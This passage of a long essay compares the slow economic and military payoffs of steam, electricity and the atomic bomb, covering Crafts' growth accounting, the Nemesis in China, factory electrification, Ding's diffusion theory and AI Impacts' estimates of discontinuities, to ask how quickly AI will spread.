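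Crafts used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker into a part from more equipment and a part from greater efficiency. To find steam's contribution, he multiplied the growth of steam horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income, then added the yearly saving from cheaper steam power.

Steam's estimated contribution to growth from 1870 to 1910 was small. Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year and steam engines earned 2.2 per cent of national income, which gives a contribution of 0.09 percentage points a year. The real cost of a horsepower fell by half, adding another 0.05 points. Railways, which Crafts calculated separately, bring the total to 0.21 points.

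For steam as a whole, including railways, he found contributions of:

- 0.01 percentage points a year from 1760 to 1800;
- 0.02 from 1800 to 1830;
- 0.20 from 1830 to 1850;
- 0.38 from 1850 to 1870;
- 0.21 from 1870 to 1910.

At its peak, steam probably accounted for a third or more of all growth in output per worker. That peak came about 80 years after Watt's engine, or about 100 years according to the estimates Crafts published in 2004. Over two-thirds of steam's peak contribution came from railways, which spread much faster than factory engines. The first major line opened in 1830, and Britain had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s. Even at its peak, steam added less to annual growth than the 0.68 percentage points that computers and telecommunications added in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

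Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, disputes both Kanefsky's count of engines and his method. The official factory returns behind much of Kanefsky's work covered only textile mills until 1860, and even the broadest return, in 1870, left out flour mills, waterworks and many factories. Bottomley searched newspapers, tax records and engine makers' registers for every stationary engine in the county of Suffolk. He found about 5,200 horsepower in use in 1870, compared with 1,792 in the return. He then extended the Suffolk result to the whole country and estimated that its steam capacity was about 60 per cent above Kanefsky's figure.

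He objects to the method because a social saving assumes that a substitute exists. London's four sewage pumping stations had engines totaling 2,528 horsepower, while a good waterwheel gave about 40 and needed a river with a steep fall. Even the market town of Bury St Edmunds, which needed only about 8 horsepower to raise its drinking water, could not get that much power from its river. When a city has no other way to remove its sewage, the price difference between two kinds of engine understates what it would lose without steam.

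This is a strong argument about the later nineteenth century, when cities were large and steam was common. It gives less support for an earlier transformation. Bottomley himself found only 16 engines in Suffolk in 1837, and steam power there then doubled every six or seven years. Suffolk was a farming county with expensive coal, so Lancashire may well have adopted steam earlier, and Kitsikopoulos has raised the estimate of steam horsepower in 1800. But nobody has shown that steam transformed the British economy before 1830.

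A single town could change much faster than the country. In 1841 Ipswich had 17 windmills with a combined capacity of about 116 horsepower. Five years later a flour mill opened there with two steam engines that together gave about 128 horsepower and ran in any weather.

### The *Nemesis* in China

The First Opium War between Britain and China, from 1839 to 1842, began after Chinese officials confiscated and destroyed British merchants' opium. The British navy could defeat any Chinese fleet at sea, but it was much less useful inland, because large sailing warships needed deep water and a favourable wind, and rivers often had neither.

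The *Nemesis*, an iron-hulled paddle steamer built at Birkenhead by the Laird family, reached China in November 1840. It had a flat bottom and needed only six feet of water when fully loaded. The East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain, had ordered it in secret and left it off its list of ships. The Victorian Web describes its commander, William Hall, as a navy man over forty who had studied steam at Glasgow and gained experience on American river steamers.

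On 7 January 1841 the *Nemesis* helped to destroy a squadron of war junks near the mouth of the Pearl River, below Canton. According to a contemporary report on The Victorian Web, the next day it took up a position about 1,100 yards from a fort with 100 guns, in water so shallow that the defenders could aim only four small guns at it, and bombarded the defenders. The British superintendent, Charles Elliot, said the *Nemesis* had done the work of two line-of-battle ships, the largest warships of the time. He was praising his own side, but the position of the fort's guns explains why he was impressed.

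Steamers also made the sailing fleet more useful. They could tow a line of boats or a becalmed warship against wind and current, so an attacker no longer had to wait for the weather. *History of the Indian Navy. (1613-1863)* records that in the attack on Canton the *Nemesis* towed one division of the attacking force, while another Company steamer, the *Atalanta*, took a position where it could fire along the line of batteries in front of the city.

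In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argues that steamers broke a stalemate in which Britain controlled the sea and China the interior. In 1842 the British went up the Yangtze and captured Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal that carried grain to Beijing. China accepted British terms at Nanjing the following month. Without steamers, the expedition would have been much slower and more dangerous.

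Steam was not enough by itself, however. The Yangtze campaign involved more than 70 ships and 13,000 men, according to Adrian Marshall's history of the *Nemesis*, as quoted in Bookish.asia's review. Sailing ships carried most of the heavy guns. British troops had better muskets and artillery than most of their opponents and could draw on men and supplies from India. The Chinese government also had to defend a long coast without knowing where the next attack would come.

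Some Chinese officials saw at once what the steamers could do. By 1842, Chinese shipyards had built paddle-wheel boats, but men inside had to turn the wheels by hand because nobody there could yet make a steam engine. China's arsenals launched their first steam warships in the late 1860s, so Britain's lead over China in such ships lasted more than 25 years.

That lead gave Britain Hong Kong, an indemnity and access to five ports, but not control of China or success in every later battle. In June 1859 British steam gunboats attacked the Taku forts, which guarded the river route to Beijing. The defenders had blocked the river with barriers and strengthened their guns, and they drove off the attackers, killing or wounding more than 400 of them. An Anglo-French army took the forts a year later, mainly by attacking from the land.

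### How soon rivals replied

Britain had no comparable lead over other industrial states. France began the *Gloire*, the first seagoing armoured steam warship, in 1858 and launched it in November 1859. Its armour, about 12 centimetres of iron over a wooden hull, could resist the explosive shells that had made wooden warships vulnerable. Britain had more to lose because it had far more wooden battleships than France. The French lead lasted about a year, as Britain launched the *Warrior*, a larger and faster ship with a hull made entirely of iron, in December 1860 and had it in service the next year.

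In the American Civil War, an ironclad gave the Confederacy a much shorter advantage. On 8 March 1862 the *Virginia* destroyed two wooden Union warships at Hampton Roads, and their shot did it little harm. The Union's own ironclad, the *Monitor*, arrived that evening. The two ships fought for hours the next day, but neither could sink the other. The *Virginia*'s advantage had lasted one afternoon. The Union had started building the *Monitor* months before because it knew that the Confederates were armouring a ship.

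HMS *Dreadnought* had a larger effect on the balance between navies. Britain began building it in October 1905, launched it in February 1906 and had it in service by the end of that year. Most earlier battleships carried four very heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. The *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, and its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than its predecessors. It suddenly made every existing battleship second-rate, including those of the British navy, which had the most.

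Germany's first dreadnought, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, less than three years after Britain's *Dreadnought*. The United States had begun designing its own before the *Dreadnought* was launched, so Britain was first to finish a ship that other navies were already considering. Britain gained some time because Germany also had to enlarge the Kiel Canal, which took until 1914. But the new ships also made Britain's lead in older battleships count for less. When war began that year, Britain had more dreadnoughts than Germany, but less than twice as many.

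Rivals could respond quickly because they already had shipyards, engine works and trained engineers. They could also learn about a large ship long before it was ready to fight. No industrial power of this period had the thirty-year naval lead that some writers claim could have let it dominate the world.

### Keeping artisans and machines at home

British governments tried to stop other countries from catching up. In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled artisans for work abroad, and artisans who refused to come home could lose their property and their rights as subjects. From 1774 Parliament banned the export of machines for making cotton and linen, and later acts extended the ban to other industries. The restrictions on artisans lasted until 1824. The government then allowed more machinery exports under licence, and Parliament repealed the remaining export bans in 1843.

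Skills leaked abroad throughout this period. The English engineer Isaac Potter built a Newcomen engine at a mine in what is now Slovakia in 1722, only ten years after the first one in England. Boulton & Watt supplied an engine for the Paris waterworks around 1780. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 without telling the authorities his trade. By the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island, built largely from memory. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was making textile machinery in what is now Belgium by about 1800, and his son John later built steam engines there on a large scale.

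Officials could search ships for machinery, but they had no way to detect designs that a mechanic had memorized. The bans may still have slowed some rivals, since smuggling was risky and one emigrant rarely knew how to make every part of a machine. How much is hard to tell, because other countries also had different fuel costs and less need for the engines. In the United States, where nobody needed British permission to build an engine, steam did not overtake water power until the 1860s.

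By that time France and the United States were building their own engines, railways and armoured ships, and Prussia was building engines and railways. Steam had taken more than a century to add much to the overall strength of any of these states. A finished steamer could decide a battle in an afternoon against a side that had none, but several powers soon had steamers, so none kept the advantage to itself.

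## Does advantage go to the inventor or to the best adopter?

Electricity and the computer, like steam, produced large gains only long after their invention, though the delay was shorter than for steam. If a technology's large gains take decades to arrive, the inventor may have lost its lead by then, and the country that uses the technology most widely may benefit more than the country that had it first.

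### Factories before and after the electric motor

Economists usually illustrate this delay with the historian Paul David's comparison of the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. David (1990) dates the electrical age from the light bulb of 1879 and Edison's power stations in New York and London in 1881. By 1899 electric light had reached 3 per cent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. When many economists wondered in 1990 why computers had done so little for productivity, David pointed out that the microprocessor was about as old as the light bulb had been in 1900.

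*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the steam-powered system that factory owners had to change. One large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts drove the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

From 1883 some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys. The motor let the mill use cheap water power from a dam upriver, but the looms worked as before. In the early 1890s, steam was usually still cheaper for factories that needed a lot of power.

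Later in that decade, engineers began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, so that one group could stop while the others ran. Finally, they gave every machine its own motor, which made the shafts unnecessary. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, most of the benefit came from the freedom this gave owners to redesign the factory. The building no longer had to support heavy shafts, so it could be a light, single-storey structure with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Owners could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

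Few owners would scrap a working factory to get these advantages. Electricity from power companies also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917. Then its price fell, and in the 1920s firms built many new factories designed for electric power. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. In the figures Devine reproduces, output per hour of work in American manufacturing grew by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 per cent in the next ten years. This acceleration was unusually broad, occurring in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

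Electricity was not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and to keep experienced workers. Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading at the same time. Still, David and Wright find that the industries that electrified most also tended to get more output from their capital, which suggests that electricity mattered. But evidence from individual factories is scarce because the original records of the manufacturing census no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) instead uses reports that North Carolina's labour department published between 1905 and 1926.

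The forty-year delay depended partly on the price of power, the age of existing factories and the supply of workers, so it could have been shorter in another country or decade.

### Ding's diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote *Engines of Power* with Allan Dafoe, has applied this history to the rise and decline of great powers. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he had studied past industrial revolutions for lessons about competition in AI, and that the evidence went against the usual explanation. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) proposes an alternative.

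Ding calls the usual explanation "leading sector" theory. It holds that a breakthrough creates a few fast-growing industries, and that the country that dominates them early earns something like monopoly profits, which let it overtake its rivals. The theory predicts an early rise for the country with the breakthroughs and the strongest new firms.

*Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarises Ding's theory that long-run growth comes from the adoption of general-purpose technologies across many sectors. The country that spreads such a technology most widely should rise, even if another country invented it, and the gains should come late. Ding thinks the supply of ordinary engineers matters more here than the number of brilliant inventors, because thousands of firms have to adapt the technology to their own work.

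| Period | Leading-sector explanation | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain rose through cotton textiles and steam | Britain rose because machinery spread through many industries |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Dominance in chemicals and electrical goods should have favoured Germany | The United States rose through machine tools and standardised parts |
| Third Industrial Revolution | Dominance in electronics should have carried Japan past the United States | The United States stayed ahead because its whole economy took up computers |

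Ding concludes that steam spread too late to have caused Britain's rise, and the growth figures for steam before 1830 support him. He instead credits iron machinery and the mechanics who could build and repair it. He makes a similar judgement about electricity, whose large effect on American productivity came in the 1920s, after the United States had overtaken Britain.

Japan is the most useful test because the two theories predict different outcomes for it. Japanese firms led in several of the new electronics industries in the 1980s, yet Japan did not overtake the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises Ding's explanation that American employers could draw on a much larger pool of programmers and computer scientists.

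Ding's reviewers accept that earlier writers paid too little attention to diffusion, but they doubt that his theory can predict anything. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) ask whether anyone can identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Daniel Drezner thinks the theory explains the past but, without a way to do this, gives little guidance about the present. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the related problem that a country's training system may look effective only because diffusion succeeded there.

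Ding's treatment of steam and electricity makes this objection harder to answer. They are the two standard examples of general-purpose technologies, but in his account machine tools and mechanisation decided the contests of those periods instead. Someone choosing among the candidates in 1800 or 1880 could easily have chosen wrongly. Beyond his three historical cases, Ding also tests the link between software engineering skills and computer use across a larger set of countries. This evidence supports his claim that skills help a technology spread, but it does not establish that wider diffusion makes one great power overtake another.

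Population size is another possible explanation for the Japanese case. David Kang, a third contributor to the roundtable, argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States, whereas China is. In 1990 Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed roughly twice the output per person to equal the American economy. Ding could reply that his theory concerns productivity, where size matters less, but the same productivity lead may bring much more power to a very large country than to a small one.

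### Electricity in the armed forces

Ding and Dafoe ask whether armies and navies also benefit late and unevenly. They use the term "general-purpose military transformation" for the process by which a technology such as electricity changes a whole military. They predict that the effects will come through many different applications, which makes them hard to foresee; that part of the benefit will be indirect, because more productive factories can make more weapons; and that the largest effects will come after a long delay.

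People at the time failed to foresee what electricity would do in war. Between 1889 and 1911, writers imagined shells that gave electric shocks and currents that could explode a distant ammunition store. Armed forces instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of their guns. During the First World War, British radio intelligence helped to track German submarines, and some observers considered it the most important factor in defeating them.

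Ding and Dafoe use mass production as their example of the indirect benefit. American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined, and Allied planners ranked the German electricity supply among their most important bombing targets. The United States Navy is an example of the delay. It could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully. Senior officers opposed radio because they thought it would weaken their authority on their own ships.

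Ding and Dafoe also predict that militaries able to draw on a strong civilian industry will benefit most. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the American army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100, so even a rich country's army had trouble keeping its electricians. The army also found its separate direct-current systems increasingly expensive to maintain, and it eventually adopted the alternating current that civilian power companies used.

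Russia's military pioneered some uses of electricity, although the country's electrical industry was much weaker than Britain's. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 Russian operators jammed Japanese naval radio. But Russia bought its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments abroad, and its own industry could not replace them when the First World War cut off imports. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian messages and marching orders, and they took about 100,000 prisoners.

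Russia was poorer than Britain in many ways, so its defeat may have had little to do with electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore use submarines, which had few civilian uses, as a comparison. If general poverty or a backward military culture explained the electrical gap, Russia should have been equally bad at submarines. But it had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any abroad, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships and Russia's best class sank eight.

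The comparison is a sensible control, but it is a weak measurement because the British submarines in the Baltic were a small detachment far from home. Their sinkings are poor evidence about the British submarine force as a whole. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that a state can master one weapon without the broad industry needed to modernise everything else. If so, relying on a general industrial lead is risky, because a weaker rival might still match the leader in the one application that matters most.

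Ding and Dafoe draw several conclusions about AI:

- Its main military effects will probably come from communications, intelligence, logistics and help with decisions, more than from autonomous weapons.
- These effects may not fully arrive until around the 2050s. Modern AI began with advances in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, in the early 2010s, and electricity needed about four decades.
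- Militaries with many AI engineers to draw on will benefit more than those with a few star researchers.
- AI may strengthen the powers that are already ahead. Drezner and the political scientist Michael Horowitz had suggested that a commercial technology would spread quickly and narrow the gaps.

The date is the least secure of these conclusions because it applies electricity's timetable to AI, and that timetable depended on conditions peculiar to American industry around 1920. Ding and Dafoe themselves warn that AI differs from electricity, partly because some AI systems can act autonomously. Their distinction between fast progress in a field and fast adoption is more useful than the date, since researchers can improve a technology every month while most organisations keep working as before.

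### Money and habits

For narrower inventions, Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a state's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the armed forces have to change. Rich, established powers do well when an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, but they may do badly when it requires a new organisation, because past success has given influence to people who are good at the old way of fighting. An innovation that is expensive and also requires major reorganisation should spread slowly and give its first successful users a longer advantage.

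Aircraft carriers are hard to adopt because a navy has to pay for the ship, its aircraft and its escorts, and also train pilots and deck crews and work out how to use everything together. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, which entered service in September 1918. But the Royal Air Force controlled naval aviation for most of the next two decades, and the navy's leaders still expected battleships to decide a war at sea, with aircraft used mainly to find the enemy and slow him down.

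The American and Japanese navies kept control of their own aircraft. A 1926 American law required carrier captains to be qualified fliers, which gave ambitious officers a reason to learn to fly. Both navies came to use carriers for large independent attacks, and Japan used six to attack Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Britain had the ships, the money and a long head start, but within about twenty years it had lost its lead in carrier warfare to these two better-organised navies, while Germany never completed a carrier.

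Some inventions are much easier to adopt than the carrier. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country, which they call the adoption lag. They covered 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data that go back to the early nineteenth century. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred the date from how use grew afterwards. If use followed the same curve in two countries but ran 20 years later in one, that country probably started 20 years later.

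The average lag was 45 years, but it was roughly 120 for steam and motor ships, about 50 for electricity and the telephone, around 15 for the personal computer and less than ten for the internet. Newer technologies have reached countries faster, which is the best statistical reason to expect AI to spread more quickly than steam did. However, the recent inventions in the data are also different in kind from the early ones.

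A country can adopt a technology soon after its invention and still use it little. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries now start using new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, while the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. Rich countries can differ too. Using Comin and Hobijn's data, Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan in 2000 to 2005, although both countries could easily obtain them.

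### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base a general view of AI on this history. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will set the pace, and that AI will remain a tool people can control.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing a better AI method from making useful products, adopting those products and then, more slowly, changing working practices and law. Benchmarks measure the first. A model may pass a law exam, but a firm still has to find out which legal tasks the model can do reliably, and decide who checks the results and who pays for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also give less weight to counts of people who have tried a chatbot, since many of them use it for only a small part of their working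 time.

Adoption will probably be slowest where errors are dangerous. One example is a program meant to warn American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but it missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it at a hospital. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the warning was of little use. Hospitals with such an experience will want long trials before they trust the next system, however capable it is.

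### AI that helps with its own adoption

People who expect faster change with AI argue that much of the equipment it needs is already in place. Electrification required power stations, wiring and motors, and owners had to abandon factories that still worked. A company that wants to use AI usually has computers and an internet connection, and its supplier can add a new model to existing software overnight. Suppliers still have to build data centres, but one data centre can serve customers in many countries.

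The second reply is that AI may do some of the work of reorganisation itself. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, but an AI system may be able to read a company's documents, write the software that connects its databases, and train its staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that an employer could use much like a new colleague, with little special preparation. Wei and Solingen raise a similar possibility in the roundtable on Ding's book, that AI might replace workers so quickly that its self-replication would drive its diffusion.

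The first reply seems right, but it removes only the part of David's explanation that depended on buildings and cables. It also fits the short lags Comin and Hobijn found for the internet. The second reply is much less certain. A drop-in worker resembles the single motor that turned 1,200 looms in Taftville, because both fit the old arrangement and leave it unchanged. If David's account applies to AI, drop-in workers will bring modest gains, and larger ones will come only after somebody redesigns the work.

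An AI system might do the redesigning as well. But it would then run into obstacles like those that delayed naval radio, which worked well enough but threatened the people who had to approve it. Managers can refuse to give up authority, and regulators and insurers may insist on evidence that takes years to collect. Much of what a company knows is also not written down. Competition weakens some of these obstacles, since a new firm has no old departments to protect and can take customers from one that does. Competition has less effect on hospitals, courts and armies, where new competitors rarely appear.

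National productivity figures will not settle the disagreement soon, because they would look flat for some years on either view. Historians also still find it hard to separate the several causes of the American surge of the 1920s. Comparing firms would be more informative. On David's account, established firms that add AI to their existing routines should gain little, while firms designed around it should gain far more. If established firms gain nearly as much without reorganising, the electrical precedent is a poor guide to AI.

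Researchers could also record how many hours of human work it takes to put each new generation of models into routine use at a bank or a hospital. Those hours should fall steeply if AI is taking over the work of adoption. If the time from release to routine use stays the same while the models improve, institutions are probably causing the delay.

Comparing countries would help test Ding's theory. Suppose firms in two countries can buy the same models at the same price, but one country has many more engineers who know how to apply them. Ding would expect that country to pull ahead. If AI can do the engineers' work, however, that country's advantage should shrink with each new generation of models, and control of the best models would matter more than having many skilled users.

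## How large a jump was the atomic bomb?

Steam, electricity and the computer improved and spread over decades. The atomic bomb, which arrived in a single summer, is the usual example of a sudden jump. The size of that jump depends on the measure. The first bombs were about seven thousand years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per kilogram, but they may have been no advance in energy per dollar.

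### Counting a jump in years

Both results come from AI Impacts, a research project by Katja Grace, Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collects possible cases of abrupt technological progress to help judge whether AI is likely to produce one. It measures each jump by how many years ahead of the old trend it was.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose the best machine of its kind scored 600 five years ago and scores had been rising by two points a year. A new machine now scores 800. At the old rate, that 200-point gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

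Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year instead of a constant amount. For these the calculation uses doublings:

discontinuity = (doublings in the new step × years per doubling at the old rate) − years since the last record

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It also labels a discontinuity "robust" when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation. If the old data are sparse or erratic, a point can be centuries ahead of the best guess without being very surprising.

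The researchers also have to decide what the old trend was. They normally assume it was linear or exponential, and use the average rate between two data points instead of fitting a curve to all the data.

### Energy per kilogram

For explosives, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) uses the relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT that gives the same explosion as one unit of mass of the explosive in question. TNT itself therefore scores 1. Three explosives determine the result:

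- gunpowder, from about the year 800, at roughly 0.5;
- hexanitrobenzene, from 1942, the strongest chemical explosive before the bomb, at roughly 1.8;
- Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, at roughly 4,500. It weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT.

These rounded values are enough to reproduce the calculation:

1. From gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene, the factor rose 3.6 times, which is 1.85 doublings.
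2. This took 1,142 years, so each doubling took about 620 years.
3. From hexanitrobenzene to Fat Man, the factor rose 2,500 times, which is 11.3 doublings.
4. At the old rate, 11.3 doublings would have taken about 7,000 years. Only three years had passed, which hardly changes the answer.

Grace (2015) puts the same figures in terms of tree stumps. The weight of explosive needed to blow up one stump in the year 800 could blow up more than three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later.

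The figure of seven thousand years is very rough. The old trend contains fewer than two doublings, so a small error at either end changes the rate a great deal. If gunpowder scored 1.0 instead of 0.5, the figure would be more than fifteen thousand years. If the best chemical explosive scored 2.0, it would be about 6,400. Fitting a straight line through the first two points, instead of an exponential curve, gives about four million years. When AI Impacts left gunpowder out, the jump still came to more than three thousand years.

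The data came from an online timeline of explosives and a table on Wikipedia. AI Impacts left out many improvements between 800 and 1942, but it checked that no earlier explosive beat hexanitrobenzene, so the omissions would matter only if they suggested a different trend.

Fat Man's 4.7 tonnes include the casing and machinery, while the chemical figures cover only the explosive. Many conventional bombs were about half casing by weight, so comparing whole bombs would add about one doubling, or 600 years. Every reasonable version of the calculation gives thousands of years, but it can't support a much more precise figure.

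Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, looks for the cause of the jump in physics. Compressed hydrogen, the most energetic chemical fuel in her table, holds 142 million joules per kilogram. The weakest nuclear source, tritium decay, releases more than four thousand times as much. Nothing in the table lies between them, so an inventor working up from chemical explosives had no intermediate energy source to use.

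That gap alone does not guarantee a jump, since inventors often make poor use of a powerful principle at first. Jet-propelled cars could in theory go far faster than cars with piston engines, but the first to take the speed record beat it only slightly. Grace argues that an atomic bomb cannot start out weak like this, because the chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to run.

A commenter on her post objected that engineers later built very small nuclear weapons. The American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from impure plutonium might blow itself apart before most of the material had reacted. This is a good objection to the claim that the first bomb had to be able to destroy a city, but it barely weakens the claim about energy per kilogram. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it still released over four hundred times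 as much energy as the same weight of TNT.

### Energy per dollar

If the aim is to make explosions cheaply, and their weight does not matter, energy per dollar is the better measure. AI Impacts compared several explosives by what they cost for each ton of TNT equivalent:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
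| Atomic bomb, 1946, marginal cost | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, average cost | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The marginal cost is the cost of one more bomb once the factories exist. AI Impacts divides $25 million a bomb, or $335 million in 2014 dollars, by a yield equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT. The average cost also includes the factories and the research. The Manhattan Project cost about $20 billion in 2014 dollars, and the United States had made nine bombs by the end of the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll, with a combined yield of about 180,000 tons.

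On these figures, an early bomb cost about 1.6 times as much as the equivalent TNT, or more than ten times as much including development costs. AI Impacts concludes that the bomb did not clearly improve on older explosives. It lacks a long enough record of earlier prices to calculate a discontinuity in years.

The evidence for these prices is thin. The $25 million figure comes from an anecdote about the Nagasaki mission, in which an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what his bomb had cost. The TNT price of 44 cents a pound comes from a 1918 congressional hearing, but AI Impacts treats it as a price from 1920. American prices rose by about a third between those years, so the correct figure in 2014 dollars is probably nearer $14,000 a ton, almost the same as the bomb's. But demand for explosives was huge in 1918, and TNT may have been much cheaper by 1945.

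The comparison also leaves out several costs. The cost of the atomic bomb covers the whole weapon, while the cost of TNT covers only the filling, not the casing or fuse. Neither figure includes the aircraft and crews. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) thinks omitting the aircraft and crews may matter most, because one aircraft can deliver an atomic bomb while delivering the same energy in small bombs takes a fleet, and the aircraft seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried.

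Haste also made the first bombs more expensive. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how the Americans pursued uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel, along with several ways of enriching uranium, so that one failure would not stop the project. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. Enrichment took about 60 per cent of the budget. The project abandoned centrifuges, which small teams got working after the war and which proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

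A country working at a peacetime pace might therefore have built a much cheaper first bomb some years later. The high cost in 1945 reflects what the United States would pay to have the weapon before the war ended more than what a bomb had to cost. Per ton, the planned weapons of 2013 would cost about a fortieth of an early bomb's marginal cost, though some may be refurbished older weapons.

### Tokyo and Hiroshima

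A third measure is destruction per sortie (one flight by one aircraft). On the night of 9–10 March 1945, a fleet of American B-29 bombers burned a large part of Tokyo in the most destructive conventional air raid of the war. Five months later, a single B-29 dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

| | Tokyo | Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that dropped bombs | 279 | 1 |
| Bomb load | about 1,700 tons, mainly incendiaries | one bomb, equal to about 15,000 tons of TNT |
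| Area destroyed | 15.8 square miles | 4.7 square miles |
| Deaths | about 84,000 to 100,000 | about 70,000 to 140,000 |
| Area destroyed per bomber | 0.06 square miles | 4.7 square miles |
| Deaths per bomber | about 300 to 360 | about 70,000 to 140,000 |

The higher figure for Hiroshima includes people who died of burns, injuries and radiation by the end of 1945.

The Tokyo and Hiroshima raids killed comparable numbers of people, and the Tokyo raid destroyed more than three times as much area. A large air force could already ruin a city in one night, but the atomic bomb let a single aircraft do it. Per bomber, the Hiroshima raid destroyed about 80 times as much area and killed several hundred times as many people. Counting the two other B-29s that flew to Hiroshima to take measurements and photographs reduces each ratio to a third of that value.

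Tokyo is also a demanding comparison, because its crowded wooden districts burned unusually well. The average American attack on a Japanese city used about 170 aircraft and killed fewer than 2,000 people. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that matching the damage and casualties at Hiroshima would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of conventional bombs.

By that estimate, one bomb with the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT did as much damage as 2,100 tons of conventional bombs. A single huge explosion wastes much of its energy on rubble it has already made at the centre. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only about a hundred times the area. Incendiaries are efficient because the burning city supplies most of the heat. Comparing energy per kilogram therefore exaggerates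 how much more damage the atomic bomb could do.

AI Impacts has no trend for destruction per sortie, but bomb loads give a rough idea of how fast it was growing before the atomic bomb. The German Gotha bombers that raided London in 1917 carried about 400 kilograms each, and the B-29s over Tokyo in 1945 averaged about six tons. Loads had risen fifteenfold in 28 years, doubling about every seven. If one atomic bomber did as much damage as 220 ordinary ones, the bomb added nearly eight doublings at once, or about 55 years of progress at that rate. Bombing methods were improving as well as loads, so the true trend was probably steeper and the jump smaller. AI Impacts would class a jump of this size as moderate.

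### Which measure matters?

Estimates of the jump include seven thousand years, a few decades and none at all, and people disagree about which to use. AI Impacts chose cost partly because theories of gradual progress make a clearer prediction about it. Grace describes two such theories. In one, possible projects get a little cheaper every year and people carry out each one as soon as it is worth doing, so few projects are suddenly worth much more than they cost. In the other, people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and they usually find many small ones.

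Grace rejects the first theory as an explanation for the bomb, though it seems to fit because the bomb was both very powerful and very expensive. A few years earlier, most physicists had not thought a bomb possible, so nobody had been waiting for its price to fall. She thinks the bomb gives some support to the second theory.

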